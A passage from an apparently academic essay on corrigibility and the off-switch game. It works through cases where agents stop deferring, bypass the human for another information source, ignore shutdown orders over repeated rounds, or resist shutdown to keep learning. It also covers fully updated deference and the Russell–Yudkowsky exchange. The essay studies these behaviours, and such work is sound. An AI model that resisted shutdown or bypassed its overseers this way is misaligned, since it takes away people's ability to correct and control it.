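The agent defers as long as it thinks it is more likely than the human to be wrong. The last column shows why it stops deferring at 95% confidence. Waiting and acting lead to different results only when the human refuses. A refusal saves one unit if the action is bad and loses one if it is good. As the agent grows more confident, it expects a smaller share of refusals to be justified, even though the human's error rate hasn't changed. At 95%, it expects justified and mistaken refusals to be equally common, so waiting is no better on average than acting.

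The agent stops deferring at a higher confidence when the human is more reliable. If she erred once in a thousand verdicts, it would defer until it was 99.9% confident. A penalty for asking lowers the threshold, as a higher error rate would. If the penalty is 0.03 and she errs 5% of the time, the agent stops deferring at 92% confidence.

An agent can reach this point after very few answers. Suppose it starts at even odds and the human, who errs 5% of the time, approves the action. Its confidence rises to 95%, where waiting and acting are worth the same. If it proposes the action again and she approves again, with an independent chance of error, its confidence rises to 99.7%. On pragmatic value alone, it should not ask a third time. This agent considers only the current round. An agent that anticipates what it will learn may behave differently.

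Theorem 2 also sets a limit on confidence. For a normal belief with a mean other than zero, its formula makes Δ positive exactly when

1/σ² < E[dπ/dU] / (|μ| Pr(correction))

The left side is the precision of the robot's belief about the action's value. The robot defers only while this precision is below the limit on the right. The limit is higher if the human's verdicts follow the action's value closely, and lower if the robot expects many corrections or has a strong view of the action's value.

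Both terms on the right also depend on σ, so the limit is hard to read off in general. For Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' error curve, in which β measures how error-prone she is, it simplifies. The following result is our own derivation. The robot defers exactly when

1/σ² < 1/(2β|μ|)

For a positive mean, this follows from multiplying the normal density of U by the probability that she refuses. When the precision is 1/(2βμ), the product is symmetric about zero, so an action she refuses is as likely to be worth +x as −x. The losses from refusing good actions then cancel the gains from refusing bad ones, as they do at 95% in the two-outcome example. With higher precision, the refused actions are good on average, so the robot does better by acting. The argument for a negative mean is the same, with approvals in place of refusals.

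With a mean of 1 and β = 0.1, the human is very reliable when the stakes are high, and she approves an action worth 1 with a probability of 99.995%. The limit on precision is then 5, or a standard deviation of about 0.45. A robot with higher precision acts without asking, even though a robot at the limit still assigns a 1.3% chance to the action being harmful. Halving β doubles the limit, and the limit disappears if the human is perfectly rational, in agreement with Theorem 1.

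### Epistemic value shrinks too

An active inference agent's second reason to ask, the information it gains from the verdict, disappears once the agent is certain. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) explains that epistemic value is approximately the mutual information between hidden states and observations, or the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about the state. An observation can't remove more uncertainty than there is. According to *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023), epistemic value is highest when the agent expects an observation to resolve its uncertainty completely.

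In the two-outcome example with a 5% error rate, an agent that is 90% confident has 0.33 nats of uncertainty left, and a verdict removes 0.21 nats on average. At 99% confidence, 0.056 nats are left and a verdict removes 0.026. At 99.9%, the figures are 0.008 and 0.003.

This information prolongs deference while it lasts. With κ = 1, the agent keeps asking until it is about 98.6% confident, rather than 95%. The agent that started at even odds would therefore ask again after the first approval but act after the second. A smaller κ would prolong deference further. For any positive κ and ε, though, the pragmatic loss from waiting eventually outweighs the information, because as confidence approaches 1, the loss approaches κε and the information approaches zero. If the human never errs, both reasons to ask last until the agent is certain and then vanish together, which leaves the tie in the corollary.

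Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, proves a related result for agents that plan many steps ahead. At each step, the advantage of planning that allows for future observations over planning that assumes there will be none is at most a constant times the square root of the expected information gain, so it shrinks to zero as the information gain does. The bound is loose. In one round of the two-outcome example, with a human who never errs and an agent that is 99% confident, it limits the benefit of her verdict to 0.33, while the actual benefit is 0.01. Wei adds that in many environments the value of information falls to zero within a few steps, after which an agent that minimises expected free energy performs almost as well as one that plans optimally for reward. A confident active inference agent therefore has little protection beyond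 what an ordinary reward maximiser has.

Researchers in active inference generally treat this loss of curiosity as normal. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* (Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues, 2022) notes, in discussing insight in problem solving, that "more certainty involves less exploration". *Consciousness in active inference* states that when an agent is confident in its model and its policies offer similar epistemic value, pragmatic value dominates its behaviour. This is sensible for an animal looking for food, which would waste energy by searching places it already knows. But if an agent's questions also give humans a chance to stop it, its loss of curiosity removes that safeguard.

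### Does the human lose anything?

If the agent's beliefs are correct, the human has little reason to regret that it acts without asking. When she is rational, she loses only Δ, which is tiny for a confident agent. When she is fallible, she is better off if it doesn't ask. An agent that is right 99% of the time gives her 0.98 per action if it acts on its own, but 0.94 if it must wait for her verdicts and obey them even when they are wrong, which is 5% of the time.

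The toddler in the self-driving car is the clearest case. The car has already determined what it should do. The toddler might notice that something was wrong but could hardly work out what it was or how to respond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the problem to the toddler's limited reasoning, and say the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Adults can be in the toddler's position when a task is too fast for them. Wängberg and colleagues give the example of trading shares within milliseconds.

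*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) develops this defence furthest. In its model, a human gives a robot an order in every round, and the robot infers θ from her orders before choosing an action. The paper proves that a robot that acts on its average estimate of θ does at least as well for her, in expectation, as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if she is rational. As the robot learns θ, its obedience declines until it disobeys only her suboptimal orders, which would have made her worse off. Its advantage over the obedient robot is eventually larger when the human makes more errors, but takes longer to appear because her orders are noisier evidence of what she wants.

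This is a good argument for letting a robot's autonomy grow with its knowledge, but it assumes that confidence and knowledge grow together. The agent can't tell whether its confidence is justified. Its decision to stop deferring depends on the values of p and ε in its own model, so 99% confidence has the same effect either way.

Suppose two agents each consider a thousand actions and are 99% confident that each one is good. In fact, 990 of the first agent's actions are good, but only 800 of the second's are. Both calculate that waiting would leave the human worse off by 0.04 per action, so both act without asking. The first agent is right to do so. The second is overconfident, and its human gets an average of 0.60 per action when she would have got 0.75 if it had waited.

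Milli and colleagues accept that a robot's model of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be partly wrong, and warn that its "autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. A wrong prior can produce such confidence, which then makes the error harder to discover.

A good Bayesian agent that is confident about what a human wants can still be corrected, provided that it receives her objections. If she refuses an action that the agent is 99% sure of, its confidence falls to 84%. A second, independent refusal lowers it to about 21%, and the agent no longer wants to act. In Milli and colleagues' model, a human who objected persistently and for good reasons could change the robot's mind, because it receives an order in every round even if it then disobeys. In the off-switch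 game, an agent confident enough to act without asking receives no verdict, so it never gets the evidence that could lower its confidence.

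## Will an agent that expects to learn stop deferring early?

So far, the agent has stopped deferring only once it was confident. An agent that plans ahead may stop sooner. If it can predict that it will eventually know what people want, it can also predict that a shutdown today would prevent it from using that knowledge. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. A "fully updated" agent has learned everything it can about its goal. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation, MIRI, is the standard statement of the problem.

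### The argument

Arbital describes an agent that gives each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a one-third probability of being the true one. No single outcome is close to the best for all three, so the agent can't settle on a compromise. It also believes that, whichever function is correct, humans left to themselves will pursue something that does fairly well by it.

The agent begins to favour U₁ and acts on it. Then it sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. Given what it believes about humans, it concludes that U₁ was wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ with a probability of one half each. It could carry on with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, pursue the average of U₂ and U₃, or shut down and leave everything to the humans. It prefers shutting down to pursuing the average if

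½U₂(a) + ½U₃(a) < ½U₂(h₂) + ½U₃(h₃)

Here a is the best outcome the agent can reach by pursuing the average, h₂ is what the humans would achieve if U₂ is correct, and h₃ is what they would achieve if U₃ is correct.

This can favour shutdown, as a made-up example shows. Suppose pursuing the correct function scores 100 and pursuing a wrong one scores 0, so choosing between U₂ and U₃ at random scores 50 on average. If the best compromise scores 40 either way and the humans would score 60 on their own, the agent's best option is to shut down. It can prefer this even if it believes it is far more capable than the humans, because they know which function is correct.

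This works only if the candidates are varied enough. Arbital points out that if U₂ values only paperclips and U₃ only staples, a universe filled with half of each would probably beat anything humans would plausibly do. With ten such candidates, an equal split would score only 10 on each, so leaving the outcome to humans would be better if they could reach 20. A realistic agent would consider far more than ten possibilities, which strengthens the case for shutdown.

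The objection is that the agent could instead avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as possible about which function is correct, and then optimise for what it has learned. If it expects to identify the correct function with probability 0.95, staying on to learn is worth 95, compared with 60 for shutting down. In this example, staying on is better whenever the agent's chance of finding the correct function exceeds the fraction of the optimum that humans would reach without the agent.

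The agent can reach this conclusion before it learns anything. Arbital argues that if we can predict that the agent will eventually want to run things without human interference, a sufficiently intelligent agent can predict this too, and will behave as if it had already updated. This is slightly too strong, because a Bayesian agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move. Suppose it is 60% confident that an action is good and is about to consult a source that errs 1% of the time. Its confidence will become either 99.3% or 1.5%, but the probability-weighted average is still 60%. The agent can still predict that it will soon be nearly certain one way or the other and will then have little use for a human's verdict, which is enough for the objection to hold.

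The comparison may still undervalue shutdown, because the humans could correct the agent's program and restart it, or build a better agent, instead of going on without help. If the agent expected them to reach 97 this way, it would prefer to shut down. But it would have to trust the new version to pursue the correct function, which would be hard if the humans planned to give that version a goal that the current agent considers impossible.

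### Can designers prevent the agent from learning?

Designers might try to remove the agent's incentive to stay on by making it believe it can't find out which function is correct. Arbital argues that this would also remove its reason to defer.

For shutdown to be attractive, the agent must believe that humans will pursue U₂ if U₂ is correct and U₃ if U₃ is correct. But then the agent can learn which function is correct by watching them. If humans instead behave the same way whichever function is correct, the agent can't learn this by watching them, but shutdown is attractive only if their behaviour scores well on both functions. If humans can find something that scores well on both, the agent can probably find something better, so it has no reason to leave the task to them.

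The designers could also make the agent uncertain about its goal in a way that is unrelated to human behaviour and that no observation could resolve. Such an agent would have no reason to defer to humans, who know no more about its goal than it does. It would average over the possible goals, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted. If it gives paperclips a probability of 0.7 and staples 0.3, it will value each paperclip at 0.7 and each staple at 0.3. It will then make only paperclips, assuming both are equally easy to make, and will have the same reason to avoid shutdown as an agent that never had any doubts.

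The same happens in active inference. If no observation depends on the preference state θ, no policy can provide information about it. The epistemic term is then zero for every policy, and G reduces to −κ times the average utility.

The dilemma shows that an agent with a reason to defer can also learn from humans, but it doesn't show that learning is quick or harmless. In the numerical example, shutting down is still better if the agent's chance of identifying the correct function is below 0.6. Learning may take years, during which an active agent with the wrong goal could do damage. The argument is therefore most convincing for very capable agents, and Arbital's claim is about sufficiently intelligent agents.

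### Consulting a better source

An active inference agent uses expected free energy to score whole policies, and the score can include the beliefs the agent expects to hold after each observation. The objection therefore translates easily into active inference, although we derived the calculations below ourselves.

Suppose the agent in the two-outcome example is 60% confident in its action, and the human gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time. The agent also has a second source of information about θ, perhaps a large archive of the human's past choices, which is wrong 1% of the time. It can consult this source instead of the human and act only if the answer is favourable. With κ = 1, the options score as follows.

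| Option | Expected value | Information about θ (nats) | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Propose and wait for the human | 0.55 | 0.48 | −1.03 |
| Bypass the human and consult the source | 0.59 | 0.62 | −1.21 |

Waiting is worth p − ε, as before. By the same reasoning, consulting the source is worth p minus the source's error rate. Bypassing the human is therefore better by 0.04, the difference between the two error rates. The epistemic term increases this advantage to 0.18, because a more accurate source is also more informative.

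Once the agent has consulted the source, the human's verdict can't change its mind. If the source approves the action and the human refuses it, the agent is still 89% confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference is "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration".

The better source could be the same human. If the agent can observe three of her judgements about the action, each with an independent 5% chance of error, the majority will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. Following the majority is worth 0.593, compared with 0.55 for obeying a single verdict. This is close to the case Arbital describes, since the agent gets its information from humans but makes the decision itself. This gain depends on her errors being independent. If she misunderstands the action in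 the same way each time, three judgements are no better than one, and an agent that treats them as independent becomes overconfident.

A source can do better than the human in this example only if she makes mistakes. If she never errs, waiting is worth 0.60, and a perfect source is worth the same. The agent in Arbital's argument has a different reason to avoid her decision. Shutdown would end everything it could do later, and it expects to do those things better than she can.

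Whether an active inference agent defers also depends on how it plans. The simplest agents choose between fixed sequences of actions. They can score "consult the source, then act" and "consult the source, then switch off", but not "consult the source, then act only if the answer is favourable". Consulting and then acting regardless has an expected value of 0.20 and a G of −0.82. Waiting for the human has a lower G, −1.03, so the agent prefers it. Waiting makes the action depend on her verdict, a condition the agent can't include in its own plans. An agent whose plans can depend on future observations recognises the full value of consulting the source and bypasses her. Better planning therefore makes the agent less deferential here, even with the same beliefs and preferences. If κ is below about 0.4, the simple planner bypasses her too, because the additional information outweighs the loss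 in expected value.

Epistemic value can also give the agent a reason to protect itself from shutdown, because it learns nothing while it is off. Suppose it expects to get a perfectly reliable answer tomorrow to a yes-or-no question with even odds, which would provide 0.69 nats. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 30% chance that someone will turn it off today, so it expects to lose 0.21 nats. With κ = 1, it would prevent the shutdown even if doing so made the outcome up to 0.21 units worse for the human.

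An expected-utility maximiser would do this only if an answer it got tomorrow might improve a later decision. Uncertainty gives the active inference agent a reason both to ask humans questions and to stop them from switching it off.

### Repeated rounds

The original off-switch game ends after one round, so a robot that shuts down gives up no later opportunities. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to many rounds and lets the robot stay on but do nothing for a round.

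In their example, the game has 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut off. In a one-round game it would comply, because it has learned that the action is bad. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, skip the rest of this round and propose the second action in the next. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the second action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 in every round. A rational human will approve it only if it is good, so staying on is worth 49.5 on average, while shutting off is worth 0. The robot therefore disobeys her instruction to shut off, although it never takes an action she has refused.

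Part of the problem is that the human can refuse only by shutting the robot off. Freedman and Gleave add a third response, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. A rational human will say "wait" if another action would be good, and will tell the robot to shut off only if none would. A robot told to shut off therefore has nothing to gain by staying on.

This repair assumes that she knows about every action the robot might propose. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that she has overlooked an action worth 1 per round. With 99 rounds left, it can expect to gain 9.9 by ignoring the shutdown instruction and proposing that action. The longer the robot expects to operate, the more it can gain from even a small chance that she has overlooked something.

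The "wait" response has another benefit when the human is fallible, as we can show with the two-outcome example. Suppose an action is worth either +1 or −1 in each of 100 rounds, and the agent is 97% confident that it is good. Each of the human's verdicts has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, and the agent never sees the results of its actions. If there were only one round, the agent would act without asking, because its 3% chance of being wrong is lower than her 5%. Over 100 rounds, we can compare three plans.

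| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Act in every round without asking | 94.0 |
| Ask once, with a refusal meaning permanent shutdown | 92.0 |
| Ask, with a refusal meaning "wait", and ask again if she refuses | 96.4 |

In the plans that involve asking, the agent acts in every remaining round once she approves. In the last plan, it gives up on the action if she refuses twice. This last plan is best because the answers guide all the later rounds, and a mistaken refusal usually wastes only one round. If a single refusal means permanent shutdown, a mistaken one loses all 100 rounds, so the agent should act without asking.

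Expecting to learn can make an agent defer for longer. At 97% confidence, an agent that thinks only about the current round has already stopped asking, while one that plans ahead still asks at least once more. This holds only if the agent can keep learning after a refusal. When a refusal would end its learning for good, planning ahead makes the agent avoid being refused.

Freedman and Gleave also expect human errors to become more common over many rounds, because long plans are hard to evaluate. They suggest that the human should approve only plans that keep asking for her approval of small, simple actions. One commenter on the post doubts that small actions are safe to judge, because people asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection could understand each bit and have no idea what the message would do. The reply concedes that choosing the right scale is an unsolved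 problem. A single action could be bending a piece of wire, making paperclips or running a paperclip factory.

Smaller actions also mean more questions. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. So the best robot will sometimes act without asking, but it will still shut off if the human tells it to.

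Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and they find the way their robots fail somewhat reassuring. Most of the robots pause, wait for more information or do something cautious, and they are unlikely to carry out a plan that the human has just refused. However, the robot in the 100-round example respects each refusal only because it trusts the human's judgement of the action, so an agent with a more accurate source than the human would not have this reason to hold back.

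### When the agent knows more than the human

The off-switch game suggests an answer to the objection. Staying on to learn is an action like any other, so the agent could propose it and let the human decide. Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, makes this point in an exchange with Yudkowsky, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He considers an agent whose preferred action is to do nothing and keep observing. If this might be harmful, perhaps because it uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, the agent can't be sure the human will allow it, so it has a reason to ask. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with the agent going ahead.

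Theorem 1 supports him when the human is rational and knows the value of letting the agent continue. If staying on is worth 95 and shutting down 60, she will let it stay on. If she presses the button anyway, that is evidence against staying on, as Thorstad emphasises. Suppose the agent in the numerical example now sees a 5% chance that overriding the humans would lead to a catastrophe worth −1,000. Staying on would then be worth about 40, less than the 60 for shutting down, so it would prefer to shut down.

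Arbital anticipates this reply. An agent that sees humans approaching the button will update on that evidence as on any other, and will then trust its updated beliefs. A shutdown request can lower its opinion of its current plan, but gives it no reason to think it will still be wrong after taking the request into account. To prefer shutdown, it would have to believe that humans will do better than anything it could work out, even after learning all it can from them. That is most plausible if the humans know something it can't find out, and least plausible if it knows important things that they don't.

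Garber and colleagues study this situation in the Partially Observable Off-Switch Game. In the file deletion example, the assistant's best choice was to run old code without asking. A second version of the example shows that this can happen more often when the human knows more, although we might expect the opposite.

The operating system now has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and the code has two types, A and B. All six combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following payoffs.

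| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always ask and for her to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. She then knows that a question means code B, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two. This raises the average payoff to 1.33, compared with at most 1.17 if the assistant always asked. In this example, the best plan has the assistant defer less when the human is better informed.

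Letting the human and the assistant communicate doesn't necessarily restore deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant always waits, but almost never waits if it is given one more possible message.

Unlimited communication brings back the two extreme cases, in which one side knows everything the other does. If the human can tell the assistant everything she has observed, it never needs to defer. This is a one-round version of fully updated deference with a perfectly rational human. If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer. The agent can therefore remove the difference in knowledge by learning from the human or by informing her, but only informing her lets her make the decision without making the result worse.

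The standard epistemic term rewards an active inference agent for reducing its own uncertainty, but not the human's. The agent would inform her only if doing so served the preferences in C or helped it learn something. She may also be unable to absorb everything it knows. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) claims to guarantee corrigibility, even over many steps and with partial observation, by giving deference its own utility function.

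Garber and colleagues consider why anyone should object to an assistant that acts without asking if this maximises the human's payoff. One of their answers is that the payoff function may leave out something she wants, in which case an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise her payoff may be acting against her real preferences.

### Would the agent be wrong to refuse?

Suppose the agent that stays on to learn has the true utility function among its candidates, updates correctly, and is better than humans at pursuing what they want. Then it is right to think that shutdown would be worse for them, and the person trying to shut it down is making a mistake.

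On this view, the objection combines two other problems, which are serious but not specific to deference. The designers may have given the agent a prior that excludes the truth, or the agent may be very capable but have inaccurate beliefs. Competition could encourage the second problem if developers select systems more for what they achieve than for how well they estimate their own uncertainty.

Russell responds to Yudkowsky in much the same way. He says that MIRI's example requires an agent that is completely certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero. In a sketch on Astral Codex Ten, such an agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and the only thing it doesn't know is the colour. When the humans try to shut it down, it asks them their favourite colour. They say red, and it kills them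 and makes red paperclips. Like the agent that was unsure which drug satisfies people most, it has real uncertainty about human preferences, but about the wrong thing.

Yudkowsky replies that the agent doesn't need to be certain, because it will stop exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, and that it can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to leave the agent's average estimate far from human values. Russell thinks a small error would be tolerable. An agent whose final goal gave people 99.9% of the utility they could have had would probably still leave them much better off than their own efforts would. The two disagree mainly about how far from human values the agent will be when it finishes learning. Astral Codex Ten describes the central question as whether the agent could end up with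 a wrong model that nobody can correct.

The objection is still serious even if it depends on the agent having a wrong prior. Neth's worry about the one-round game applies here too, because if uncertainty keeps the switch working only when the prior is right, it protects people mainly when they need it least. Yudkowsky adds that even an agent with a perfect learning rule would not be corrigible. It would do what people want, but if they later found an error in the rule, it would not let them fix it. According to Arbital, an agent likewise has the same incentive to protect its rule for learning a goal as it would have to protect a fixed goal.

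Russell thinks this undervalues learning. He compares learning human preferences to finding the square root of a number with a trillion digits. Nobody could guess the answer, but someone can write an algorithm for finding it and prove that the algorithm is correct, which is real progress. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. He doubts that anyone knows such a rule, and nobody has a comparable proof that one would work.

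A more modest defence is that agents may be a long way from learning all they can. Research on how people form and express preferences might progress as quickly as AI does, so designers could always give an agent a model of human values good enough for its current abilities. Uncertainty could then serve as a temporary safeguard while people look for a better one. But an agent can stop deferring before it has finished learning if it expects to learn more by staying on and plans far enough ahead for this to matter.

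## What if the agent's prior over preferences is wrong?

According to Russell, an agent can be completely certain of a terrible goal only if its prior ruled out every better one. Priors can also be wrong in less drastic ways, and a human can correct some of these errors far more easily than others.

### Three faults

Suppose Alice doesn't want the expensive hotel, but Rob starts out 99.9% sure that she does. Rob's prior still gives the truth a probability of 0.1%, which evidence can raise.

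Suppose Rob considers only two possibilities, that Alice wants comfort or that she wants to save money, when she actually wants a quiet room. His prior gives the truth a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise it, because zero times any likelihood is still zero.

Rob could also have a sensible prior over Alice's preferences but be wrong about what follows from them. It might know that she wants quiet but read the noise ratings backwards, which is a wrong map from θ to value. Or it might mistake her silence for approval, which is a wrong map from θ to behaviour.

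In an active inference agent, these faults lie in different parts of the model. Overconfidence is a fault in the probabilities over θ, and exclusion is a fault in the set of values θ can take. The two maps are the function U(θ) and the human's policy π. The preference distribution C can be the same in every case, because an agent with any of these faults still favours outcomes that are good for the human according to its model.

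In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) call an agent's model misspecified if its prior gives no probability to the true account of how actions lead to consequences. By this definition, a prior that strongly favors a wrong account is still correctly specified if it gives the true one some probability.

### How many times does the human have to say stop?

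Suppose the agent in the two-outcome example is 99.9% confident that its action is good, and the human can tell it to stop as often as she likes. The agent hears every command but obeys only once it thinks the action is more likely to be bad than good. She gives the wrong command 5% of the time, independently each time. We calculated the figures below ourselves.

A stop is 19 times as likely if the action is bad (0.95) as if it is good (0.05), so each stop divides the odds that the action is good by 19. The odds start at 999 to 1 and fall to about 53 to 1 after one stop and 2.8 to 1 after two. After the third, the odds favor the action being bad. The table shows the agent's confidence in the action for this case and two others.

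| Stops so far | Starts at 99.9% | Starts at a million to one | Starts at 99.9%, with a 10% chance that the human answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 99.998% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 99.96% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 99.3% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 28.8% | 81.7% |
| 8 | under 0.001% | 0.006% | 39.5% |

An agent that starts at a million to one is about a thousand times more confident than the first agent, but it needs only two more stop commands. The number of commands needed grows with the logarithm of the odds, so if designers merely set the prior much too high, the human can correct the error fairly quickly. The correction may still come too late, because even the first agent keeps going through two commands, and some actions can't be undone.

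If the agent starts at p = 1, no number of stops will lower p. It has to treat eight stops in a row as eight mistakes, although its model gives such a run a probability of about 4 in 100 billion.

The last column shows how much the number of stops needed depends on the agent's model of the human. This agent is no more confident in its action than the first one, but it gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that the human's commands are coin tosses. It needs eight stops instead of three. After the third, it is 93% sure that her commands are random, because random commands would explain the stops even if the action were good. Only a longer run of stops, which a random human would be unlikely to produce, makes it doubt the action instead. If the same agent started at a million to one, it would need 19 stops.

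A different hypothesis about the human can make the agent almost impossible to persuade. Suppose the agent assigns a 1% probability to her stop button being stuck and sending the same command whatever she wants. Three stops lower its confidence from 99.9% to 92.2%, but further stops raise it again, because a long unbroken run fits a stuck button better than a human who sometimes errs. After 50 stops, its confidence is back above 99%. A single mistaken "go" would then persuade it to stop, because it would prove that the button works.

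Certainty about one action can also weaken an agent's deference on others. If an agent is certain that its action is good and initially assigns a 10% probability to the human answering at random, eight commands to stop will leave it practically certain that she does. It will then assign no pragmatic value to waiting for her verdict on any later question where it leans towards acting.

### Growing confident in a wrong answer

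A prior that excludes the truth can make some orders impossible to obey. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot which acts on an estimate of θ will never follow an order unless some θ in its model makes that order the best choice. In their example, the robot scores actions on two features and knows only that the human attaches some weight to each. Three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights are, one of the outer actions is worth at least as much as the middle one, so the robot never picks the middle action. If we read that action as stopping, the robot won't obey an order to stop, even if it is the first order it receives.

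In general, a robot like this doesn't remain uncertain, even though none of its hypotheses fits the evidence well. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the data come from a source outside the model, a Bayesian's posterior becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses as evidence accumulates. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show for a much larger class of models that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-probability that a hypothesis loses on each observation, compared with the truth. For many well-behaved models only one hypothesis is closest, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017),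 so the agent becomes certain of it.

Suppose Rob's prior allows only two possibilities: Alice loves comfort and approves 80% of the expensive hotels it proposes, or she is saving money and approves 30%. In fact she chooses by noise level and approves 60%. The comfort hypothesis is closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.105 nats compared with 0.192, so each answer adds an average of 0.087 nats to the log-odds that she loves comfort. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and she approves 60 of the first 100 proposals, the odds in favor of comfort are more than 6,000 to 1. If Rob also assumes that a comfort lover refuses expensive hotels only by mistake, it will start booking without asking, even though Alice has a good reason, noise, to refuse two in five.

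The data contain evidence that something is wrong. Someone who approves 80% of proposals should have approved about 80 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 4, so 60 approvals is five standard deviations too low. Bayes' rule doesn't use this evidence, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another.

Berk also showed that the posterior need not converge. Suppose Alice approves exactly half of Rob's proposals, and Rob considers only the hypotheses that she approves 60% or 40%. Both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, so the log-odds between them follow a random walk. After 10,000 answers, approvals and refusals will typically differ by about 100, which is enough for odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. Later answers can produce equally extreme odds in favour of the other, so Rob is nearly always close to certain but changes its mind from time to time.

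In these examples the evidence doesn't depend on what Rob does. Esponda and colleagues extend Berk's result to agents whose actions affect what they observe, and find that beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit what the agent observes under the mix of actions it has taken. If Rob proposes only hotels in the city centre, it will settle on the best explanation of how Alice responds to those and may never propose the quiet suburban hotel that would reveal what its model is missing.

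A robot can be designed to check whether any of its hypotheses about a person's preferences fits her behavior. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down so that it carries cups closer to the table, when the robot's model of her preferences doesn't include distance from the table. The robot estimates both what she wants and how closely her actions follow from any preference the model can represent. If the pushes look nearly random under every hypothesis, the robot concludes that its model can't explain them. Bobu and colleagues tested this method with human participants and an arm with seven joints. They warn that a robot can still mistake a gap in its model for slight noise in the person's input, especially if the model is flexible enough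 to explain almost any single push.

It is hard to say how much an agent should defer after it finds that the human's behaviour doesn't fit its model. In the off-switch game, a human whose choices look random isn't worth waiting for, so this finding would make the agent less deferential. Milli and colleagues instead treat a poor fit as a reason to defer. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often each order matches the action it would have chosen after learning from that order alone. If the match is poor, the robot treats its model as incomplete and obeys from then on. In simulations where the robot lacked some of the features the human cared about, this earned more reward than always trusting its estimate. But the designers had to decide in advance to interpret a poor fit as a flaw in the robot's model rather than as evidence that the human chooses badly.

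### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies an agent whose prior over θ is right but whose map from θ to value is wrong. Carey adapts the model from Milli and colleagues, in which a human gives orders and the agent decides whether to follow them, and adds the possibility that the programmers made a mistake.

The agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. The human's parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has the correct reward function with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it uses 2 + 52θ because of a sign error, and it doesn't know that such an error is possible.

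| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky option, value with the sign error | 2 | 54 |

The faulty agent prefers the risky option for either value of θ, so nothing it learns about θ can make it choose the safe one. In 5% of games the agent is faulty and θ is 1. Each of these games loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no game can be worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever orders the human gives. We calculate that it is −1.05 if her orders are perfect, so she would do better never to switch the agent on.

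Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the agent has set out towards the risky option but before it gets there. The order makes no difference if the agent decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty agent compares 0 for shutting down with 2 or 54 for continuing, and carries on.

In active inference terms, the human's order still carries information about θ. If she is rational, she asks for the safe option exactly when θ is 1, so her order provides 0.69 nats, enough to determine θ. But this information doesn't change the agent's choice. An agent that interpreted the order correctly would raise its estimate of the risky option's value from 28, the average of 2 and 54, to 54. Carey's faulty agent doesn't learn even this, because it uses the same faulty function to interpret her orders. According to that function, the risky option is always best, so the agent treats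 a request for the safe one as a mistake, which is equally likely for either value of θ.

Epistemic value offers little protection here. Suppose the agent does interpret orders correctly and can either act at once or let the human choose. Acting is worth 28 under its faulty function, while letting her choose is worth only 1.5, because the agent expects her to take the safe option when θ is 1. The 0.69 nats it would gain from her choice outweigh this difference only if κ is below about 0.026.

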